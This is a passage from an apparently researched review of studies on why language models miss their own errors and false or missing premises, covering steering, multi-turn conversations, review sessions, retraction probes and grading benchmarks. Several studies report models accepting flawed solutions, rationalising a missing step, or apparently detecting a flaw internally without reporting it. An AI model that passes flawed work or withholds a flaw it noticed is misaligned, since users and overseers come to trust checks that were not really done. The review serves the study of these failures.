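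Another experiment changed the model's internal state directly, a technique called steering. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Tsui calculated the average difference between these numbers when an error was in the model's turn and when it was in the user's, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn. On GSM8K, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, and to 31.4% at the highest strength tested. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. Steering recovered a little under half of the gain from moving the error to the user's turn. The word "Wait" barely changed the model's state in this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

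Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot, but their reasoning is flawed. It relies on a quantity ρ, which is above 1 if a small disturbance in the model's internal state grows as the model writes and below 1 if it shrinks. They claim that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" removes it when the word's effect is larger than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). In their proof of the second claim, however, they derive the opposite condition, that the effect must be smaller. They then match Tsui's result for "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, but under their first claim there is no blind spot at that value.

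Moving an error to the user's message in Tsui's experiment changes the error's apparent author, but it also lets the model start a new turn. When the error is in the model's own turn, the answer may already look complete, and the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn. Some of the blind spot could therefore come from the model stopping too soon. The experiment also doesn't test self-critique prompts, where the draft is in the model's previous turn and a new message asks for a check. Its figures therefore apply most directly to errors that a model might correct while it is still writing.

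### Errors the models made themselves

The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, and the models could fix most of these when a user presented them. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made in their own answers and had not corrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the GSM8K errors planted in the user's message but from only 9.9% of its own mathematics errors. A model's own errors tend to occur on problems it can't solve, and attributing them to someone else doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks. Some of the problems it got wrong were also harder than those in GSM8K.

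Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, because a model that noticed something wrong but couldn't find the right answer would still count as failing. But Tsui had no comparison group in which the models answered the question again, so lucky second attempts may explain some of the successes. The sets were also small, with only 76 to 274 errors each. Even so, disguising who wrote a draft looks like an easy precaution, though one that would leave most natural errors in place.

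### Requests that arrive in pieces

Planted arithmetic mistakes are also quite different from unsupported assumptions. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying such assumptions in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave models a request one piece at a time, so any early answer had to assume something the user hadn't yet said.

One example is a GSM8K problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. If the user has not yet mentioned the melting, a model that answers immediately will answer 3 hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs 5 hours. A later check tests whether the model can drop its first answer once it is given the melting rate.

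The researchers split 600 complete instructions in this way. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They compared several conditions:

- **Full:** the model receives the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** the model receives all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
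- **Sharded:** a simulated user reveals at most one piece per message.
- **Recap:** after a sharded conversation, a final message restates every piece and the model answers once more.
- **Running recap:** each message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds a new one. (The paper calls this condition "snowball", but it has nothing to do with hallucination snowballing.)

The main experiment tested 15 models in the full, concatenated and sharded conditions, with ten runs of each instruction and over 200,000 conversations in total. Scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95.1% of those in the full condition, so splitting the instructions lost little information. Scores in the sharded condition averaged 39% lower than in the full condition. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

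The models could often still do the tasks. Scores in the best runs of each instruction fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused the problem.

The recap condition matters most here because its last message contains every fact while the model's earlier attempts remain in the context. Laban and colleagues tested it on four of the tasks.

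| Average score (%) | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Running recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

In the recap condition, the final message restated the facts, so it gave the models the same information as the concatenated condition. This recovered about half of the points they had lost in the sharded condition. GPT-4o still scored 14.3 points below its concatenated score, and GPT-4o-mini scored 17.9 points below its own.

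These scores also allow a rough comparison between revising and restarting. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of sharded conversations. If the successful conversations kept their scores, the recap corrected 17.5 of those 40.9 points, or 43% of the failures. When GPT-4o received all the pieces in a new conversation, it failed only 9.1% of the time. Even if all of those failures were on tasks it had also failed in the sharded conversations, restarting would have corrected 78% of the original failures. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 32% for the recap and at least 69% for a restart.

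This is strong evidence that an earlier exchange can keep harming an answer after the user has supplied everything the model needs. It doesn't prove that the model's own answers cause all the harm, because the user's scattered messages also stay in the context and the conversation is longer. In a separate analysis, however, Laban and colleagues identified premature answers and too much reliance on earlier wrong answers as likely causes. They also point to long replies, which tend to introduce more assumptions, and to models giving too little weight to the middle of the conversation.

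In these artificial conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user, and nobody told the models that more information was coming. The loss also depends on the task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no drop when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because each new sentence left the earlier translations valid. The paper recommends that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result.

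### Later tests and a rival explanation

Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested seven ways of retrieving documents for a model. Retrieval improved the answers, but every method still scored lower on average when the question arrived in pieces.

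In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and Feng (2026) attribute the drop in multi-turn performance to ambiguity and argue that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap. They propose a mediator that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions before the assistant sees them, and report that this reduces the drop considerably. Ambiguity must explain some wrong answers early in a conversation, when the user hasn't yet provided the facts, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o did worse after a complete recap than after the same list in a new conversation.

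The claim about training also looks too strong. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models lost at least 31% of their accuracy when GSM8K problems were given in pieces. After special training, the same models closed 75% to 100% of that gap, reaching 92% to 100% of their original accuracy on complete problems. The smallest model became somewhat less accurate on complete problems. If training can remove most of the loss, the influence of earlier turns is at least partly a behavior that developers can change.

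### Finding the turn that went wrong

Starting a new conversation removes the model's mistakes, but it can also discard useful work. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, tried to remove only the misunderstanding. Their program, Loci, works on a list of constraints that an assistant records during a conversation.

Suppose a user wants a flight at 6 p.m. or later, but the assistant mistakenly records "before 6 p.m." and proposes an afternoon flight. The user's rejection shows that something is wrong but not which recorded constraint is mistaken. Loci therefore supposes in turn that each remaining flight is the right one and works out which recorded constraints would have to be wrong. It gives a higher probability to flights that conflict with fewer constraints.

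A constraint's score is the total probability of the flights it rules out. If the flights excluded by "before 6 p.m." have a combined probability of 0.8, that constraint scores 0.8. Loci deletes constraints with high scores, asks the user to confirm those with medium scores, and keeps those with low scores. The researchers chose the cutoffs using separate examples.

The test used a guessing game like Twenty Questions. One version included planted misreadings of the user's answers, and in another the misreadings arose naturally as Llama 3.1 8B played. Repair effort is the number of extra questions, confirmations and wrong guesses after the first wrong guess.

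| Repair method | Average cost, planted misreadings | Average cost, natural misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without the user's earlier answers | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| Confirm constraints with the user, latest first | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Confirm constraints in Loci's order | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Let Loci delete, confirm or keep each constraint | 10.0 | 8.1 |

With natural misreadings, Loci's average cost was 46% to 79% lower than the best competing method's, depending on the game's subject.

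Starting again did worst by far, which seems to conflict with the results of Laban and colleagues, but the two kinds of restart differ. In the guessing game, the assistant kept only the information that one guess was wrong, so it had to ask all its questions again and could misread the new answers too. In Laban and colleagues' concatenated condition, the new conversation starts with all the user's facts. A good restart therefore keeps what the user said but not what the model inferred from it.

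Restarting was more competitive when the assistant could easily collect the facts again. In dialogues about requests such as finding a cheap hotel, restarting took 3.17 extra interactions on average, compared with 2.63 for Loci and 3.33 to 3.54 for the simpler repair methods.

Morosini and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B judge which of its own constraints were most likely to be wrong. Confirming constraints in Loci's order took 41.1% less effort than confirming them in the model's order. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the misreading that caused an error may also distort the model's diagnosis of it. That is plausible, but Loci also calculates systematically over every possible answer, which a small model may do badly even when the error is not its own.

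Loci needs a complete list of possible answers and a user who can recognise a wrong proposal. The pump question from the first section meets neither requirement. A user who doesn't know how long the tank will take to empty has no reason to reject "6 hours".

### Reviewing the work in a fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) examines the same question about context in longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed the work under four conditions, with three runs of each. A reported problem counted as correct if it matched a planted error.

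| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | The work and full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, repeated review | The work, full history and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

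The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later corrected this after finding two problems. The original statistical tests used only the first run, and the paper wrongly claimed that the ranking held in all three runs. Also, 92% of the findings recorded for one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that the model had written them and excluded the run.

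In the new analysis, only the fresh session's advantage over the repeated review was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Its advantage over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the comparison with the reviewer that saw the request fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). The advantage over the repeated review also varied a good deal between runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% against 18.7% in the first run, but the two were level in the third.

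Language also complicates the comparison. The work and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English. That may have helped the fresh sessions, since a model may reason better in English. It may also have lowered their scores, because the program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords and may have undercounted the errors found in the English reviews. The study therefore supports using a fresh session for a second review, but it gives no good reason to expect a fresh session to do better than a single review in the original session.

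The experiment is also a weak test of whether reviewers need the original request. Showing the request didn't improve the reviews, but a reviewer can find wrong numbers and contradictions without it. And because the errors were planted rather than produced by the model's earlier reasoning, the experiment may have missed any tendency to accept the results of that reasoning.

### Why models seldom take back an answer

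Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked inside models to find out why they leave their own errors uncorrected. They studied retraction, in which a model says without prompting that the answer it just gave is wrong. They asked models to name people of a given profession born in a given city, or a child of a named parent.

The researchers kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about each fact separately, as in factored Chain-of-Verification. They then put each wrong answer in the model's turn and let the model continue.

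Llama 3.1 8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers about professions and birthplaces and 14.8% of its wrong answers about celebrities' children. Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B retracted between 1.5% and 13.2% of theirs. When the models retracted an answer, it was wrong 77% to 99% of the time.

To find out what distinguishes the retracted answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to separate right from wrong answers on unrelated trivia and science questions. They call its output the model's belief, an internal signal that marks an answer as right or wrong as the model gives it. On the new questions, the signal predicted poorly whether an answer was right but much better whether the model would retract it. It often marked a wrong answer as right, even though the model could give the correct fact in reply to a separate question.

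Yang and Jia showed by steering that this signal affects what the model does. When they pushed it towards "wrong" at the last token of an answer, the models retracted over 70% of their answers, and pushing it towards "right" almost eliminated retractions. Steering every answer towards "wrong" is useless as a check because the models also retract right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, using a separate probe to choose which answers to steer raised the share of wrong answers retracted from 26% to 74%, and 81% of the retractions were justified.

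Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing. Llama 3.1 8B stopped immediately after 74% of its answers about professions and birthplaces. Steering towards "wrong" reduced this to 0.2%, and the model often went on to mention facts, such as a birthplace, that exposed the error. Adding the word "is" after the answer, which forced the model to continue, raised retractions of wrong answers from 25.8% to 57.4%. This supports the suspicion that some of Tsui's blind spot comes from stopping too soon. But adding "is" had no effect on the questions about celebrities' children, so continuing to write doesn't always bring up the relevant fact.

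Training Llama 3.1 8B to say whether each answer was correct had a larger effect. The trained model retracted 84.5% of its wrong answers about professions and birthplaces, although the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. The original probe's output also tracked the truth more closely after training, which suggests that training changed more than the model's wording. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which retract answers far more often, and asked only about facts the model already knew. An assumption such as the pump's constant rate is different because the model has no stored fact that contradicts it.

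## Tests with missing and false premises

Experimenters can create an unsupported assumption by deleting a fact from a question and leaving the worked solution unchanged. If the pump question no longer mentioned the 600 litres, for instance, a solution that still divided 600 by 100 would rely on a tank size not given in the question. They can then count how often a checker flags the unsupported premise.

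*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a larger test of how well reasoning models grade other people's solutions.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Their dataset, called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning, contains 1,001 mathematics problems, each paired with a solution. Every solution is flawed but still ends in the answer that the original problem had, so a checker that looks only at the answer will pass it. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, a newer collection that the researchers included in case models had memorised the older two. Each solution has one of these flaws:

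- **missing premises** (258 solutions): the question lacks a fact that the solution uses
- **shuffled reasoning** (259): the steps are in random order
- **missing reasoning** (228): an essential step is absent
- **circular reasoning** (256): the solution asserts the answer in academic language instead of working it out

The grading model receives the question and the solution and gives a mark from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct. Its prompt contains a marking scheme and six marked examples. In one example, the whole question is "How many students are catching up on homework?" and the student's answer gets 0 for fabricating premises, because it uses numbers that appear nowhere in the question. The prompt therefore shows the model what kind of fault to look for, which a user who simply asks for a check wouldn't do.

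Sun and colleagues count any mark below 3 as a rejection. This is generous, because a model that takes off a mark for clumsy wording gets credit for finding the flaw.

They also built two control sets of 861 solutions each. One set has correct reasoning and correct answers, which exposes a checker that rejects everything. The other has wrong reasoning and wrong answers, which tests whether a checker can find errors when the answer is also wrong. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong solutions, and the checkers might have recognised its style, so the researchers had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested still rejected between 89% and almost 100% of these.

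### Results for models and people

| Share handled correctly (%) | Nine reasoning models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7 or more | 80.8 |
| Accepting a sound solution | 90.5 to 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Rejecting a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4 or more | 80.3 |
| Rejecting a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2 to 83.4 | 74.5 |

The rates in the last row vary widely between models. OpenAI's o1, the oldest of them, rejected 25.2% of the flawed solutions with right answers. GPT-5 rejected 51.6%, DeepSeek-R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Newer models are generally better, but even the best gave full marks to a sixth of the flawed solutions.

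The models found most of the circular solutions. Many models struggled with shuffled steps, and all of them did poorly on missing steps. But some of the missing steps are debatable flaws. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution notes that 40 miles remain after the first stop and concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart, without showing the subtraction of 15. Some teachers would accept that, and the people in the study were close to chance on solutions like it. A model's overall score therefore combines its results on serious faults with its results on omissions that a reasonable reader might forgive.

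The human results come from 195 adults in the United States, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They scored only 6.3 points lower when grading flawed solutions with right answers than when solving problems. They also took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem, while the models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving.

People's scores are not directly comparable with the models', because people graded only grade-school problems, whereas the models also graded harder ones from MATH and did worse on them. People also rejected solutions more readily, including 16.9% of the sound ones. Subtracting that figure from their rejection rate for flawed solutions leaves about 58 percentage points. The same calculation gives at most 48 points for GPT-5 and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5. By this measure, the best model distinguished flawed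 from sound solutions better than people did, even though it had some harder problems.

### Missing premises on their own

Sun and colleagues give exact figures on each flaw for three open-weight models. The table also shows how many of the flaws a probe like Yang and Jia's detected from the models' internal numbers.

| Flawed solutions detected (%), by the model's verdict / by the probe | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
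|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | 68.2 / 66.4 | 63.0 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 78.0 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 / 84.0 | 17.2 / 84.1 | 50.0 / 92.5 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 / 56.9 | 13.7 / 65.5 | 37.5 / 70.0 |
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 / 97.3 | 88.3 / 95.8 | 100.0 / 98.1 |

These models passed between 27% and 37% of the solutions that invented a premise. With shuffled steps, the probe found far more flaws than the model reported, which suggests that the model had detected the disorder but did not report it. With missing premises, the probe did little better than the model's verdict. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models failed to detect the missing premise, so there may be little hidden knowledge of this flaw for a better prompt to bring out.

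An invented number is also one of the easier unsupported assumptions to catch, because a checker can compare each figure in the solution with the question. That comparison would miss the constant rate assumed in the pump question, which introduces no new figure. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) supports this distinction. It tests models on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, and gives credit for asking a question, answering conditionally or declining to answer. Several models scored higher when a problem lacked a number than when the change to the problem affected a condition or qualifier. No model did well on all six types of change.

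### Solving the problem instead of checking the solution

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the failure to what they call answer confirmation bias. A reasoning model can easily solve these problems, so it works out the answer, finds the same answer in the solution, and does little to check the steps.

To look for this, they had Claude Haiku 5.5 label the graders' written reasoning, or a summary of it where the company hides the full text. The graders often solved the problem themselves before judging the solution. Some then missed the flaw, while others noticed something odd and made an excuse for it. In Henry's problem, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the solution never used the 15 miles, decided the student must have done the subtraction "internally", and gave full marks. The labels are only roughly reliable, since they agreed with human labels on about three-quarters of 100 examples.

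The researchers then looked for the same bias inside the models. They recorded GPT-oss-20B's internal numbers just after it finished reading each solution, before it wrote any assessment. They trained a probe on these numbers to tell sound solutions from flawed ones, using only solutions that the model had judged correctly. The probe was 89% accurate on new solutions of this kind, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted.

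Sun and colleagues infer that a right answer corrupts the model's internal representation of bad reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned only to predict the model's verdict. Such a probe would do equally well on the clear cases, where the verdict always matches the solution's quality, and would fail on the flawed solutions that the model accepted, because it would classify them as good.

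The researchers partly addressed this by training another probe on data that included fooled cases, but it still did no better than about chance on them. This result is hard to reconcile with the table above, where a probe trained on the same three groups detected 84.0% of GPT-oss-20B's shuffled solutions. The model itself rejected only 22.8% of those solutions, so the probe would have had to recognise most of the ones that fooled the model.

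When GPT-oss-20B wrongly accepted a solution, the probe's estimate from the model's internal signal that the reasoning was sound started at about 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict, as the model wrote its assessment. If the probe is tracking the verdict, the model was undecided after reading the solution and came to accept it while writing. The reasoning a model writes while checking can therefore lead it to a bad verdict, much as an early guess can lead it to a bad answer.

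### Swapping the answer inside the model

Sun and colleagues used a technique called patching to test whether the right answer causes a model to accept a flawed solution. They copied flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted and raised the final answer in each copy by one, such as from 19 to 20. They ran the model on the copy and saved its internal numbers at the position of the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution and substituted the saved numbers at that position, so that the model processed the solution as if its answer were wrong, even though the text still had the right one.

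Replacing the numbers at every layer of the network changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts from correct to incorrect, depending on the model. Replacing them at a single layer changed 14% to 47%. In a separate breakdown for solutions with missing premises, 40% to 60% of the verdicts flipped.

The right answer clearly helps these solutions pass, but the experiment doesn't establish that the models would find the original flaw without it. Changing the final answer by one adds a new error, and a checker that solves the problem itself will reject the solution for that error alone. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B had accepted a circular piece of algebra. After the change, it rejected the work because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, without objecting to the circular argument. Hiding the final answer would be a better test, because the checker would have only the steps to judge.

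Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training that rewards models for correct final answers, but they did not train any models to test this. Process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, have similar trouble. The internal experiments used only open-weight models, all the solutions were in mathematics, and the graders judged work presented as a student's. A model checking its own draft may do worse, because it wrote the flawed step and might easily write it again.

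### Unreasonable mathematics problems

Graders in that study saw a finished solution. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, gave models only a question and recorded whether they noticed anything wrong while answering it. The test set contains 1,129 flawed versions of problems from four mathematics collections, each checked by hand. About 12% lack essential information, and the rest contain contradictions, impossible situations, false assumptions or misused units.

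In one original problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter, which leaves him with $800. The edited version changes the quarter to three-quarters, so he gives away $200 more than he has. A model might report without comment that he has −$200 left, or go back to the original numbers and answer $800.

DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses, giving a full point for identifying the flaw clearly and half a point for a partial or vague explanation.

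| Model | Original problems solved (%) | Score on flawed versions (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4 | 26.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.8 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9 | 81.5 |
| Grok 3 (reasoning) | 94.2 | 89.1 |

A lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain the low scores. When Ma and colleagues counted only the problems whose original versions a model could solve, GPT-4o's score rose by less than two points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved slightly more of the originals than GPT-4o, but its score on the flawed versions was less than half of GPT-4o's.

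The reasoning models did best, but their responses were often very long. On flawed problems, they used many more phrases such as "rethink", repeated themselves more and sometimes never reached a conclusion. A model can therefore suspect a premise repeatedly and still not tell the user. One response to the edited salary problem went back and forth for over 14,000 tokens. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) also reports that models write long, unnecessary reasoning about questions that have no valid answer.

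Ma and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the prompt, "Please solve these problems with criticism." It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on flawed problems from 43.6 to 66.9 and lowered its accuracy on sound ones from 88.4% to 87.0%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, gained 6.4 points on flawed problems and lost 2.1 on sound ones. If points on flawed and sound problems count equally, adding the sentence improves Qwen2.5-7B's overall results when more than about 6% of problems are flawed, and the reasoning model's when more than about 24% are.

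Training on worked examples of good objections gave smaller gains. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 7.9 points on a separate set of flawed problems and lost 0.3 points of accuracy on sound ones. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B improved by 11.4 points and lost 3.4.

### Spotting a flaw when asked and when answering

The models almost certainly had some idea of what an unreasonable problem looks like, since a one-sentence prompt helped them so much. Ma and colleagues also showed models isolated phrases such as "there are 2.5 people" and asked whether they made sense. The general and reasoning models mostly judged them correctly.

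*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on science questions. The researchers collected faulty questions from about 100 university students and built a test set of 1,000 that two annotators both considered impossible to answer as written. One asks for the F1 score of a classifier on balanced data with 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall. Those three figures can't all be true, but GPT-4 put the precision and recall into the F1 formula and answered 0.874. When the researchers asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 pointed out the contradiction.

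| Faulty questions recognised (%) | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked whether the question is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

The hint told the model to state what prevented a valid answer if it couldn't give one. Every model did better with the hint, but all still scored well below the figures in the last column.

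Ahn and colleagues then read 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had found the fault in a question when asked about it directly, but not when answering the question. In about 35% of them, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without considering whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest. One question stated that quenching and tempering are the same process before asking about enthalpy in metallurgy, and GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the false statement.

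Every question in this test is faulty, however, so a model that always answered "yes, there is a problem" would score 100%. The last column of the table therefore can't separate knowledge from a readiness to object. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) includes the missing comparison with sound questions. In its tests on everyday questions, a model never explicitly disputed a false premise under an ordinary prompt. When told to challenge premises, it disputed 74% of the false ones but also invented objections to 57% of the sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so its objections did not help distinguish between them.

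Larger models may be better than these at telling flawed questions from sound ones, and GPT-4's explanations show that at least some of its objections were well founded. Still, the gap between the columns probably overstates the models' knowledge. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses a more careful design for programming tasks. It gives models each task as originally written, with a faulty premise, and with the faulty premise plus an instruction to look for errors. Including the original version also makes it possible to measure false alarms.

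Results also depend on how hard the false premise is to spot. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle the obvious falsehoods in early tests, and uses questions whose false premise becomes apparent only after several steps of reasoning. A model that scores well on older tests may therefore still miss a subtle flaw in a question's premises.

### Training a model to decide before it answers

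Ahn and colleagues tried to close the gap with a training method called DeIllusionLLM. The trained model begins each response with a marker that commits it either to diagnosing the question or to answering it. For each faulty question, the researchers recorded the model's ordinary answer and its response when asked whether the question was faulty. They then trained the model on both, with the matching marker in front of each.

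A single marker would have little influence on training if it counted the same as each of the hundreds of words after it. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, therefore adds the error on the marker to the average error on the rest of the response. Diagnoses also count for more than answers, which have a weight of 0.6.

After this training, Qwen2.5 72B recognised 67.8% of the faulty questions without any hint, up from 10.8%. Its accuracy on two sets of ordinary questions fell by about one percentage point or less. A version trained on GPT-4's responses gained less, reaching 42.7%. GPT-4 itself recognised 34.9%.

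It's less clear that the model learned to tell faulty questions from sound ones. Every training question had been judged faulty by at least one annotator, and each appears with both markers, so no example shows the model when it should answer without diagnosing a fault. With weights of 1 and 0.6, the model minimizes its error on the marker by choosing diagnosis at random for 62.5% of such questions. The version trained on GPT-4's responses chose diagnosis for 54.1% of the faulty test questions, 32.1% of a set of sound questions about causation, and 19.9% of GPQA. These differences could come from the style of the questions as much as from their faults. On the causation questions, 12.8% of its responses diagnosed a fault where there was none, although on GPQA it went on to answer every question. A fair test would include sound questions written by the same students.

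The scoring also treats some useful answers as failures. One question is how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water over ten years would fill, with no pool size given. The model wrote that it was assuming a pool of 200,000 litres and answered 0.91. Ahn and colleagues list this among its errors as an unjustified assumption, but the model told the user what it had assumed, as a careful answer to the pump question would.

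*RPCBench* (2026), a test using shopping-style recommendation requests, handles this better by scoring detection and response quality separately. It also distinguishes 1,300 requests that leave out something the user could easily supply from 1,020 that depend on information the system doesn't have. Asking the user makes sense for the first kind, but for the second the system has to admit that it can't know.

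### Checking premises against a database

Other methods check the question before the model starts its answer, as Audit-of-Understanding does, but bring in outside information. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, look for premises that contradict known facts. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the question as a short logical statement, such as *Nominated*(film, award).
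2. A search program finds the most relevant facts in a database.
3. A language model decides whether the statement conflicts with those facts.
4. If it does, the system adds "Note: This question contains a false premise." to the question and passes it to the model that will answer.

They tested detection on one set of questions and two sets of factual claims. The table compares asking GPT-4o-mini directly with the best of their search methods for each set.

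| False premises caught / sound items wrongly flagged (%) | Asked directly | With retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|
| KG-FPQ, questions about films and other art | 44.4 / 26.7 | 94.4 / 1.0 |
| CREAK, claims that need common sense | 72.5 / 10.3 | 92.8 / 8.8 |
| FEVER, claims based on Wikipedia | 18.8 / 1.5 | 94.1 / 16.3 |

Retrieval made detection much better, but no search method was best on every test. The one that did best on CREAK caught only 8.9% of the false premises in KG-FPQ. On FEVER, false alarms rose from 1.5% to 16.3%. Results also varied by model, with one method wrongly flagging 1% of the sound KG-FPQ questions when it used GPT-4o-mini and 60% when it used Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the published KG-FPQ rates are consistent with a sample of 90 questions with false premises and only 15 sound ones, in which case one false alarm would change the false-alarm rate by almost seven points.

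The effect on final answers was smaller. Across six models, the note raised accuracy on KG-FPQ by 1.0 to 8.6 points over asking the question alone. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, but it reached the same 92.4% accuracy with a general warning that the question might contain a false premise. The general warning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 92.4% to 86.7%, while the specific note raised it to 95.2%. A warning that appears only when the system has found a conflict is less likely to make a model treat sound questions as flawed.

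The test of final answers is also weak because the "false premise" is what each question asks about. KG-FPQ asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether Hercules is a cast member of a *Lord of the Rings* film, and the right answer to every such question is "no". Adding the note therefore comes close to telling the model the answer. A more realistic question would take Hercules's role for granted and ask how long he was on screen.

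Qin and colleagues say that their method improves on post-hoc approaches, but they did not compare it with a model checking and revising a finished draft. The "post-hoc" method in their main comparison is contrastive decoding, which changes the probabilities of the next token while the model writes. It reached 84.8% accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 89.5% for their method, but outperformed theirs with Mistral 7B. Their closest comparison with a later check is SAC3, which rephrases the question and looks for disagreement among the answers of different models. It caught 81.1% of the false premises in KG-FPQ and wrongly flagged 26.7% of the sound questions. Since SAC3 doesn't consult the database, its lower score may not be due to when the check takes place.

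A database also only helps with premises that contradict something in it. It may well record that a film didn't win an award, but it has no entry for how fast one user's pump runs in its third hour.

A probe can detect suspicious questions from the model's internal numbers, without a database. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, a probe picks out the 35% of questions most likely to have a false premise, and only those get the prompt to challenge premises. The model then disputes 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 74% and 57% when every question gets the prompt. If one question in ten had a false premise, only about one objection in four would be justified with the probe, and one in eight without it.

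### Verifying a guess first

Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, have the model check an answer before it starts working on the problem. For every mathematics problem, they tell the model that the user guesses the answer is 1 but may be wrong, and instruct it to check that guess before solving the problem step by step.

Their explanation is that a model often overlooks one of a problem's conditions, and that testing a wrong answer leads it to account for that condition. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. A hasty solver subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 and answers 10 cents. Testing a price of $1 for the ball forces the model to write out both conditions, since the bat would then cost $2 and the total would be $3. It can then find the right price, 5 cents.

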